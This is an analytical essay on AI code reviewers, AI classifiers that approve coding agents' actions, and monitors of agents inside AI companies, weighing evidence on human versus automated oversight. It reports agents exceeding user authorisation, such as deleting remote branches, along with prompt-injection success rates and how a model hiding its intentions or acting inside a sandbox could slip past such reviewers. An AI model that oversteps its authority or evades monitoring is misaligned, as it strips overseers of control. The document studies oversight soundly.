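Green's demand for evidence in advance doesn't depend on settling any of this. It could delay useful systems while people go on making their own mistakes, but the delay needn't be long. Before MiDAS sent its first penalty notice, Michigan could have had an experienced investigator check 20 of its fraud findings against claimants' actual weekly wages. At the error rate the agency later found, about 19 of the 20 would have been wrong.

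## AI reviewers of computer code

The harm in Australia and Michigan came from false alarms, but with computer code the bigger danger is usually a missed bug, because it goes out to users. Software teams have long had a colleague read a proposed change before merging it, and many now have an AI reviewer read it too.

### What code review is for

*The End of Code Review* (2026) lists four purposes of code review: finding defects before they reach users, enforcing a consistent style, passing knowledge between colleagues, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Many teams also use review to control what gets merged, by requiring a colleague to approve each change first.

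AI reviewers mostly look for defects and possible improvements. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and put more than 95% of the AI agents' comments in those two categories. Human reviewers covered a wider range, including how to understand the code, how to test it, and what a colleague might need to know.

*The End of Code Review* argues that agents can serve all four purposes more cheaply than people. This is most plausible for defects and style. An agent can also summarize every change, but the summaries keep the team informed only if people read them, and people have less reason to do so if they no longer have to decide anything.

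*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Half of those who answered the question said code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches since AI began helping people write code, and 28% disagreed. The cause could be AI-written code rather than AI review, since a reviewer learns little about a colleague's methods from code the colleague didn't write.

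In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewed developers said that AI had handled the small problems for them. If so, AI has replaced one part of human review and freed reviewers to do more of another. This change would not appear in a count of human reviews.

### One pull request, from submission to merge

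Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced an AI reviewer called Code Review that March, after the company had used it on its own code for months. Teams can set the tool to run automatically when a developer submits a change on GitHub, the website where many teams keep their code. According to Anthropic's documentation, several AI agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves and discards false positives. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average.

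The developer can fix the code or dismiss a comment by closing its thread. A person decides whether to approve the change, and the tool can neither approve nor block it. The tool's result appears beside the team's automated tests and always counts as neutral, so even a change with a serious bug can be merged unless the team writes its own rule to stop it.

Anthropic reports a case in which a one-line code change looked routine, the kind that is normally approved quickly. The AI reviewer flagged that the change would stop users from logging in to a live service. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have caught the problem alone. Human review of such changes was apparently already light, so the tool had little to replace.

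The tool doesn't review every change. It reviews changes from a fork (a separate copy of a project, which outsiders often use to propose changes) only when someone with write access asks. It also skips reviews once an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, and a review that fails or times out doesn't stop a merge. The tool posts a notice when the cap, a failure or a timeout prevents a review, but a colleague who has come to rely on the tool still has to read the notice and check the change more closely.

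### From 16% to 54%

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it had the AI review tool to 54% by March 2026. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and Anthropic described review as a bottleneck for itself and its customers.

These figures are good evidence that more pull requests now get a substantive comment from a person or a tool. They don't show whether people comment more or less than before, because the 54% evidently includes the tool's own comments. The tool finds problems in 31% of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines and 84% of those with more than 1,000, so its comments alone could probably produce a figure like 54%. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* describes the original 16% as comments from human reviewers, which is plausible but isn't stated in Anthropic's announcement.

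Suppose that the number of pull requests tripled along with code output, from 100 a week to 300, and that people wrote all of the original comments. If people still comment on 16 pull requests a week, the share they comment on has fallen from 16% to about 5%. If they comment on 48, the share hasn't changed. Either is compatible with 54% of pull requests receiving a substantive comment. In both cases, the number without one has risen from 84 a week to 138, because the tool didn't fully make up for the growth in output.

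Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the human comments separately. Excluding bot comments can lower the total considerably. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could be higher, since engineers may ignore wrong comments without marking them.

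The tool costs $15 to $25 per review, far more than the AI reviews at the AAAI conference, which cost under a dollar per paper. A team that submits 1,000 pull requests a week would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a week. The earlier argument that cheap monitoring leads to more checking depends on the monitor costing almost nothing to run, which isn't true of this tool. Managers who pay that much may want to offset some of the cost by having reviewers spend less time on review, although a team that does little review has little time to save.

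### OpenAI's reviewer and the comments people act on

OpenAI has its own AI reviewer, built on the same model as its coding agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that the reviewer checks every pull request at OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day elsewhere. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

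Other studies have measured how often developers act on AI comments, and their results vary widely. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) examined a company that introduced an AI reviewer called CodeReviewBot.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments on human-written code that led to a change | 53% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments on Codex-written code that led to a change | 46% |
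| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Comments that one company's developers accepted and implemented | 73.8% |
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | AI code suggestions that open-source projects adopted | 16.6% |

The last figure is lower partly because a developer can act on a comment without adopting the exact code it suggests. That can't be the whole explanation, because open-source developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions significantly more often. The tool's design also seems to matter. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, analysed more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools in 178 repositories (a repository holds a project's code) and found that effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained a snippet of code, or came from a review that somebody had requested.

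These figures leave out the problems the tool didn't comment on, so none of them is a detection rate. A code change made after a comment also doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors at OpenAI often use Codex to respond to comments, so a single model may write the code, criticise it and revise it, while the human author only passes the messages along.

Trębacz and colleagues recognise the danger of using the same model to write and review code. As a rough test, they compare the reviewer's comments on AI-written and human-written code, and conclude from the similar results that oversight is "not being meaningfully weakened". The test is weak because the reviewer won't comment on bugs in a blind spot it shares with the writer. Developers could also have ignored more comments on Codex-written code for an unrelated reason, such as caring less about code they hadn't written.

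Another of their tests gives some reason for concern. They varied the reviewer's computing effort and counted how many known problems it found. It consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in AI-written code, and its performance on AI-written code dropped faster as they reduced the effort. All the known problems came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test didn't cover bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the humans missed.

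The most useful evidence would be fewer bugs after merging. Trębacz and colleagues say that merged pull requests now need fewer follow-up fixes, but give no figure or comparison group. They also warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

An older experiment suggests that this worry is reasonable. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed code containing planted problems, some after seeing a review by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews missed more than half of the planted problems on average. Developers who saw these reviews found barely any planted problems that ChatGPT hadn't listed, and no more in total than developers who worked without them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the developers who saw ChatGPT's reviews found a larger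 number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

In the formula for double checking, q was close to zero, meaning that people caught almost nothing that the AI had missed. Today's AI reviewers are much better than the ChatGPT of 2024, so a team that behaved the same way would catch more bugs in total. But its human reviewers would find few extra bugs, so the team should assume it has one check rather than two.

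### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

OpenAI deliberately made its reviewer miss more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, and a tool that nobody uses catches nothing. They want each comment to have the highest possible value, which they define as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

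Suppose a bug that reaches users creates an hour of work, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth posting if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If false alarms also lead developers to ignore later comments, each one might waste an hour instead of ten minutes, which raises the threshold to 54%. A comment about a typo in someone's private notes may not be worth posting even if it is certainly correct, because it saves less time than it takes to read.

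The right threshold also depends on who else is checking. If a human reviewer would have caught half of these bugs anyway, a correct comment saves only half an hour on average, and the threshold in the first case rises from 21% to 38%. An AI reviewer tuned to work alongside attentive people will therefore omit warnings that would be worth posting if nobody else were checking. A team that stops reading its code should set its AI reviewer to comment more, and it can't assume the tool will work as well alone as it did alongside human reviewers.

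When OpenAI trains coding models, it uses automated checks to catch as many errors as possible. False alarms are acceptable there because no engineer has to read them. The deployed reviewer misses some errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, though teams can change that balance with written instructions.

Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and a little of the code around them. Trębacz and colleagues also found that when OpenAI gave a model access to the whole repository and let it run the code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

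### What happened when review bots arrived

Before language models, review bots did much simpler work. In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) extended their 2020 study to explain what happened in 1,194 open-source projects that adopted one. The bots reported how much of the code a project's automated tests covered, which a human reviewer would struggle to work out by reading. After adoption, the number of merged pull requests rose by about 10% and the number rejected or abandoned fell by about 15%.

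Wessel and colleagues conclude that developers talked to each other less, but their estimates support this only weakly. Comments on merged pull requests rose by about 2% at adoption and then declined by roughly 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the decline would take about a year to cancel out the initial rise, and the study followed projects for only a year. Developers they interviewed said that contributors could see from the bot's comment what needed fixing and didn't have to ask a maintainer (someone who runs the project). This is a believable reason for a decline, and it would mean that some of the lost discussion wasn't needed.

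An AI reviewer can take over some of these exchanges too. At the company with CodeReviewBot, developers made 88 revisions after the bot had commented but before any human reviewer had. Yet the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. In one project it rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes, while in another it fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this the bot caused, and a longer wait could mean closer review or more time spent on unimportant comments.

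Xu and colleagues studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer by comparing 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who had not. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, each with about 14% more review comments. Human contributors' pull requests also changed about a third fewer files, which should have made each one easier to read.

Copilot seems to have added to human review here, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the comment count excludes Copilot's own comments. If it includes them, they could account for the whole increase, as automated comments could at Anthropic. Maintainers also chose whether to use the tool, and those who expected more work had more reason to adopt it.

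The effect on speed is uncertain too. Xu and colleagues compared pull requests that Copilot had reviewed with all those it hadn't. They estimate that, at any given moment, the Copilot-reviewed pull requests were about 4% more likely to merge if people had written them and about 21% less likely if they came from automated accounts. But people had presumably written most of the pull requests in the comparison group, so the 21% difference may arise because automated accounts' pull requests merge more slowly with or without Copilot.

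A larger study by Zhong and colleagues covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects, from before and after AI review arrived. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that the study found agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions in some projects, depending on how they used the agents, but not with better reviews.

### A company that doubled its output

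The study by He and colleagues, described in the first section, is the most detailed account of what people do as AI-written code accumulates. It covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, with human and automated reviews counted separately. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

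The table converts the percentages in the first section into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the rollout. The "after" column adds up to 310 because total volume grew 3.1-fold.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Someone approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, and the number of reviewers grew by roughly the same proportion. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

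AI reviews rose from about 19 to about 260 on the same scale. They could have covered every pull request that people skipped, but the published figures don't show how much the two kinds of review overlapped. Up to 50 of the 310 may have had no review of either kind.

Reviewers did not seem to avoid AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. The AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. In open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* also found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an AI had written the code. AI-written code therefore adds to reviewers' work because there is more of it and each piece takes more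 discussion.

The time within which 90% of the company's merged pull requests were finished, from start to finish, rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person commented, it rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell as the company sent a smaller share of its changes through careful review, which was still slower than before the rise.

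The study found no sudden drop in quality, but bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold as developers adopted and used AI, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The researchers can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that the AI had introduced. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, which is mildly reassuring, but a security hole could easily go unnoticed for longer.

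### Merging code that nobody has read

People were already merging some code without review before AI reviewers became common. Bodkin and colleagues found that open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when they adjusted for who had submitted the code, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among contributors they call "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests with a human review was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

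Code written with AI may get less review when a person submits it than when an AI submits it alone. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* examined, 79% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. Of the pull requests that an AI had submitted alone, project members closed only 1.3% without a comment or review. Maintainers may trust a colleague to have checked the AI's work, and the colleague may expect the maintainers to check it, a situation in which social loafing is likely.

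Some companies officially allow code changes to be merged without a person reading them. Meta used to have enough reviewers for most of its code, but *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) says the company now has too many changes for people to read most of them. Meta's new system first checks whether a change is eligible, based partly on who or what wrote it. It then estimates the risk, has a language model review the code and runs a set of fixed checks. A low- or medium-complexity change that passes can merge automatically, and riskier ones go to a person.

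This design is more cautious than Meta's automated reviews of new products, in which product teams mostly decide whether to ask for a human reviewer, because engineers can't declare their own code changes low-risk. But the risk score determines which changes people read, so if it is too low for some kind of change, reviewers won't see those changes and can't correct the error. Reviewing a random sample of the automatically merged changes would show whether this is happening.

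According to *Level Up!*, OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement, and StrongDM forbids human code review in its instructions to its agents. By contrast, guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request.

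*The End of Code Review* argues that requiring people to review AI-written code gives only the appearance of assurance once agents produce more than people can read. The rise in approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company fits that description fairly well, but it doesn't show that agents are good enough to take over. To judge that, a company would need to know how many serious bugs its AI reviewer misses in the company's code, which it can't learn from the share of comments that developers act on or the share they mark as wrong. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* addresses the question more directly by testing how well AI reviewers detect bugs and examining which kinds of changes and repositories make them fail.

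Teams can also give human reviewers less work without replacing them. *Level Up!* recommends that programmers go through an AI review and fix what it finds before they send a change to a colleague, as many OpenAI engineers already do. The programmer then deals with the AI's false alarms, and the colleague receives cleaner code. But the colleague could still become complacent, knowing that an AI has already checked the code.

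AI review doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still help, since the busiest developers may be the most likely to adopt them. The strategies developers rated most helpful also included more organisational support for review, such as writing down knowledge about the code that AI tools would otherwise lack.

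## AI approval of coding agents' actions

Reviewing a pull request can't prevent damage that a coding agent does before submitting it. The agent runs commands on a developer's computer, and some of them delete files or change a live service. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can therefore stop before a risky action and ask the user to approve or refuse it. These permission prompts are human review in the full sense, because the action can't run until the user answers. In 2026 both companies introduced a mode in which a second AI model answers most of these requests for the user.

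### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering one permission prompt after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, and suggests that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because a careful reader will also approve nearly everything if nearly every action is harmless. OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99% of requests, and OpenAI considers this a strength of the model.

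Developers' own accounts are more informative. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because habits were self-reported. But 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete files or gain higher privileges.

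Users who tire of approval prompts also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not what the script does, so even a user who reads it closely can't judge the risk. Because these are all reports of damage, they don't show how often people approve harmful commands.

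A less drastic way to reduce permission prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can work without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. People therefore check fewer actions, but a properly configured sandbox limits the harm that unchecked actions can do.

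### What the reviewing model sees

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, auto mode first applies any rules the user has set to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions, but ignores very broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. With a few exceptions, the agent can then read files and edit those in its working folder without a check. A second model, the classifier, decides whether to allow almost everything else, including most shell commands.

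The classifier has to judge both how dangerous an action is and whether the user asked for it. In an example from Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches (separate lines of work on the code) from the remote copy of the project. Auto mode should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

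Codex's version, Auto-review, relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, anything the sandbox allows runs without review. When the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox, for instance to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, a separate Codex agent approves or denies the request.

The two companies also give their reviewing models different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and found that including this material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. With this limited information, however, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job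 it is trying to cancel. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, which give it more context but expose it to the agent's framing.

A blocked action doesn't usually go to the user for a decision. Both systems tell the agent why they blocked it and instruct the agent to find a safer way or ask the user. Claude Code also notifies the user, who can approve a retry, and it returns to ordinary approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Users can also keep some decisions for themselves, for example by setting a rule that Claude Code must always ask before sending code to a shared repository.

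### From 720 interruptions to three

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

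Human coverage therefore fell from 7.2% of actions to 0.03%. Overall coverage did not change, because the model reviewed exactly the actions a person would have reviewed. OpenAI's documentation accurately calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". For a developer who used to answer the prompts, the model replaces human review rather than adding to it, and oversight improves only if the model judges those 720 actions better than the developer did.

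In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of those in which prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the agent had read) led it to attempt certain attacks. Trębacz and colleagues report no figures for people judging the same cases. Anthropic has published a comparison of automated and human review.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

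Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

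People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
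| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stopped alone, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

The testers caught only six of the classifier's 116 misses, or 5%, which is q in the detection formula. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 14%, or 16. The gap is too large to be due to chance if each command was a separate test, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the classifier's misses came from a handful of commands that many testers saw, the 5% is weak evidence about other commands.

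Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

### How far the result carries

The testers had little reason to care about the computer they were protecting, since they lost nothing by approving a deletion in a test environment. Real users can lose their own work, so they may well catch more than 13.6%. But they would have to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier, and the survey and the file-damage reports both suggest that plenty of real users don't read closely either.

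One planted command per person is enough to estimate an average but not to show how people differ. The 13.6% could come from testers who were all slightly attentive or from a small group who read everything. This matters because a careful minority would lose much more by handing over their decisions. A single planted command also can't show whether people become more careful after a close call.

Anthropic chose the commands, built the classifier and sells the product. The commands were "clearly dangerous", the kind of action the classifier's rules describe. The study also gives no false alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's figures from March suggest that false alarms are rare, since an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones by Anthropic employees.

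A small independent experiment found a much higher human detection rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as spending money or sending messages. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's results imply that people who approved each action themselves stopped about 60% of these, while an automated reviewer stopped about 54%.

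The difference from Anthropic's result probably has several causes. Yan's participants had practised judging example actions, they answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A request to spend money is also easier to understand than a shell command. People can apparently be useful approvers when prompts are few, clear and often worth refusing, but developers using coding agents face almost the opposite conditions.

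Reducing prompts was not enough by itself, though. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected.

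### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.

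Unlike those in the tester study, these sessions had real consequences, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. Users still chose whether to use auto mode at the time, and Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure work by hand. If they followed that advice, manual sessions involved live systems more often than auto mode sessions and had more chances to cause serious harm.

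The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm. If the safety systems caught all 63 in each mode but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Some of the "manual" sessions may also have had little manual review, since about half of active users of the command-line version had set rules that let some shell commands run without asking.

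The classifier did worse in earlier tests, from March. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier has changed since then, so its miss rate may now be different.

Some of the 17% miss rate came from a deliberate choice to reduce false alarms. The classifier's quick first check missed only 6.6% of these cases but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flags, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. OpenAI made a similar trade-off with its code reviewer.

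In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked the agent to tidy up a pull request, but not to overwrite its history. An attentive user is well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action. The tester study gave people little chance to use their knowledge of what they meant, because the planted commands were plainly dangerous whatever the tester intended.

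A test of prompt injection shows that a reviewing model's contribution also depends on the agent it reviews. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, attempted 720 attacks on each of several models. Without checks, 19% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Auto-review cut this to 5.8%. Against Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, only about 0.1% succeeded without checks, so auto mode had very few left to stop, and none succeeded with it on. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

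### What the user did before

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode would add oversight to those sessions, because nobody was approving actions. For people who answered permission prompts, it replaces their review with the classifier's. The table shows how many of 100 dangerous commands each kind of user would stop, using the classifier's detection rate from the 52 real cases (83%) and from the tester study (89%). The careful user's 95% is illustrative.

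| Earlier habit | Stopped before | Stopped in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed all checks | 0 | 83 to 89 |
| Answered prompts like the paid testers | 14 | 83 to 89 |
| Read every prompt and caught 95% | 95 | 83 to 89 |

Anthropic acknowledged in its March post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. But it would reduce total oversight only if there were a great many such people. If a quarter of all dangerous commands occur in sessions with checks bypassed, users can stop at most 75% of dangerous commands, even if everyone else catches everything. Auto mode's classifier would stop a larger share if all users switched to it.

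Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, but not everyone will switch, because Claude Code keeps any other default a user has chosen and asks at most once whether to change it. The new default therefore mainly moves people who had been answering prompts. People who bypass checks would gain the most from auto mode, but they have to choose it themselves. Some have done so. Anthropic says that Gusto, a business software company, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks entirely.

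Some bypassed sessions also run in isolated environments where a bad command can't do much damage. Adding a classifier there would raise the detection rate without preventing much harm.

Accounts from Anthropic's customers suggest that some people reserve careful review for the work that needs it most. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally approves comments on colleagues' pull requests before they are posted. Anthropic chose these customers for its own blog, so they may be more careful than most.

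### More work to review later

The same Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and by the end it had three pull requests ready for him. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Anthropic says auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests than others, but this may be because busier developers are more likely to use it.

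When agents produce more output, the classifier has more chances to miss a dangerous command. This hardly matters if auto mode replaces people who approve commands as the paid testers did, because agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before as many got through. But auto mode lets more dangerous commands through than a reviewer who catches 95% of them, even if output stays the same.

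The extra pull requests also go to code reviewers, who at many companies are already struggling to keep up. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they check an agent's work once it has finished, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. For them, the end of the task may be the only time a person looks closely. A reviewer can still send back a badly written function at that point, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

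### Rejecting plans and rejecting prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic sees this difference as a sign that people look at plans more closely.

That is probably true, but the two percentages measure different things. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary part of the work, since the option to refuse is labeled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. A permission prompt mostly asks about a small step in a task the user has already assigned, so the user has less to object to. If only 1% of steps deserved refusal, rejecting 3% would be more than enough.

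The contrast is more useful for deciding what people should review. An agent presents a plan once per task, in plain language, and the user can check it against their own intentions, which are hard for the classifier to infer. A person who reviews plans and leaves individual commands to the classifier might provide better oversight than one who clicks through 100 prompts. Claude Code already supports this by letting a user approve a plan and then start it in auto mode. But nobody has tested whether reviewers would catch a dangerous step planted in a plan, and an agent can still do something harmful while carrying out a sensible plan.

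### The wider rollout

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the usual starting mode for interactive coding sessions on every plan, though administrators can turn it off.

The evidence for this wider rollout is thinner. Anthropic's August figures all come from Claude Code, where users get many prompts to approve technical commands. People who use the other apps may get fewer prompts and find them easier to understand. In Yan's experiment, which is closer to that situation, the automated reviewer did no better than people who approved each action themselves. That reviewer was not Anthropic's classifier, and both detection rates left plenty of room for improvement, but the tester study doesn't show whether automated or human review would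 work better in those apps.

Both companies warn against relying on these reviewers alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that they don't expect systems of this kind to do so in the future. They also say it is not meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor. To guard against such a model, they recommend additional monitoring, including of its written reasoning.

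## AI monitoring of agents' activity inside AI companies

The reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex decide on one action at a time, but an agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable. AI companies have therefore begun to run monitors over the whole record of work done by the agents their own staff use, including the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its commands and their results. Some of these agents can read the code of the company's safeguards and try to change it.

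Earlier, the main check on these agents seems to have been the employee who assigned the task, who could look at the result and report anything odd. Nobody was reading the full records, and there is now too much for people to read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), leading AI companies acknowledge that they have tens of thousands of agents working internally at any given time, and that these agents together run for far more hours than their human staff work.

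### Tens of millions of records and 1,000 alerts

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.4 Thinking examined each session within 30 minutes of its end, looking for behaviour that went against the user's intent or the company's security rules. The model categorised suspicious sessions, rated their severity and sent them to people. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, went unmonitored.

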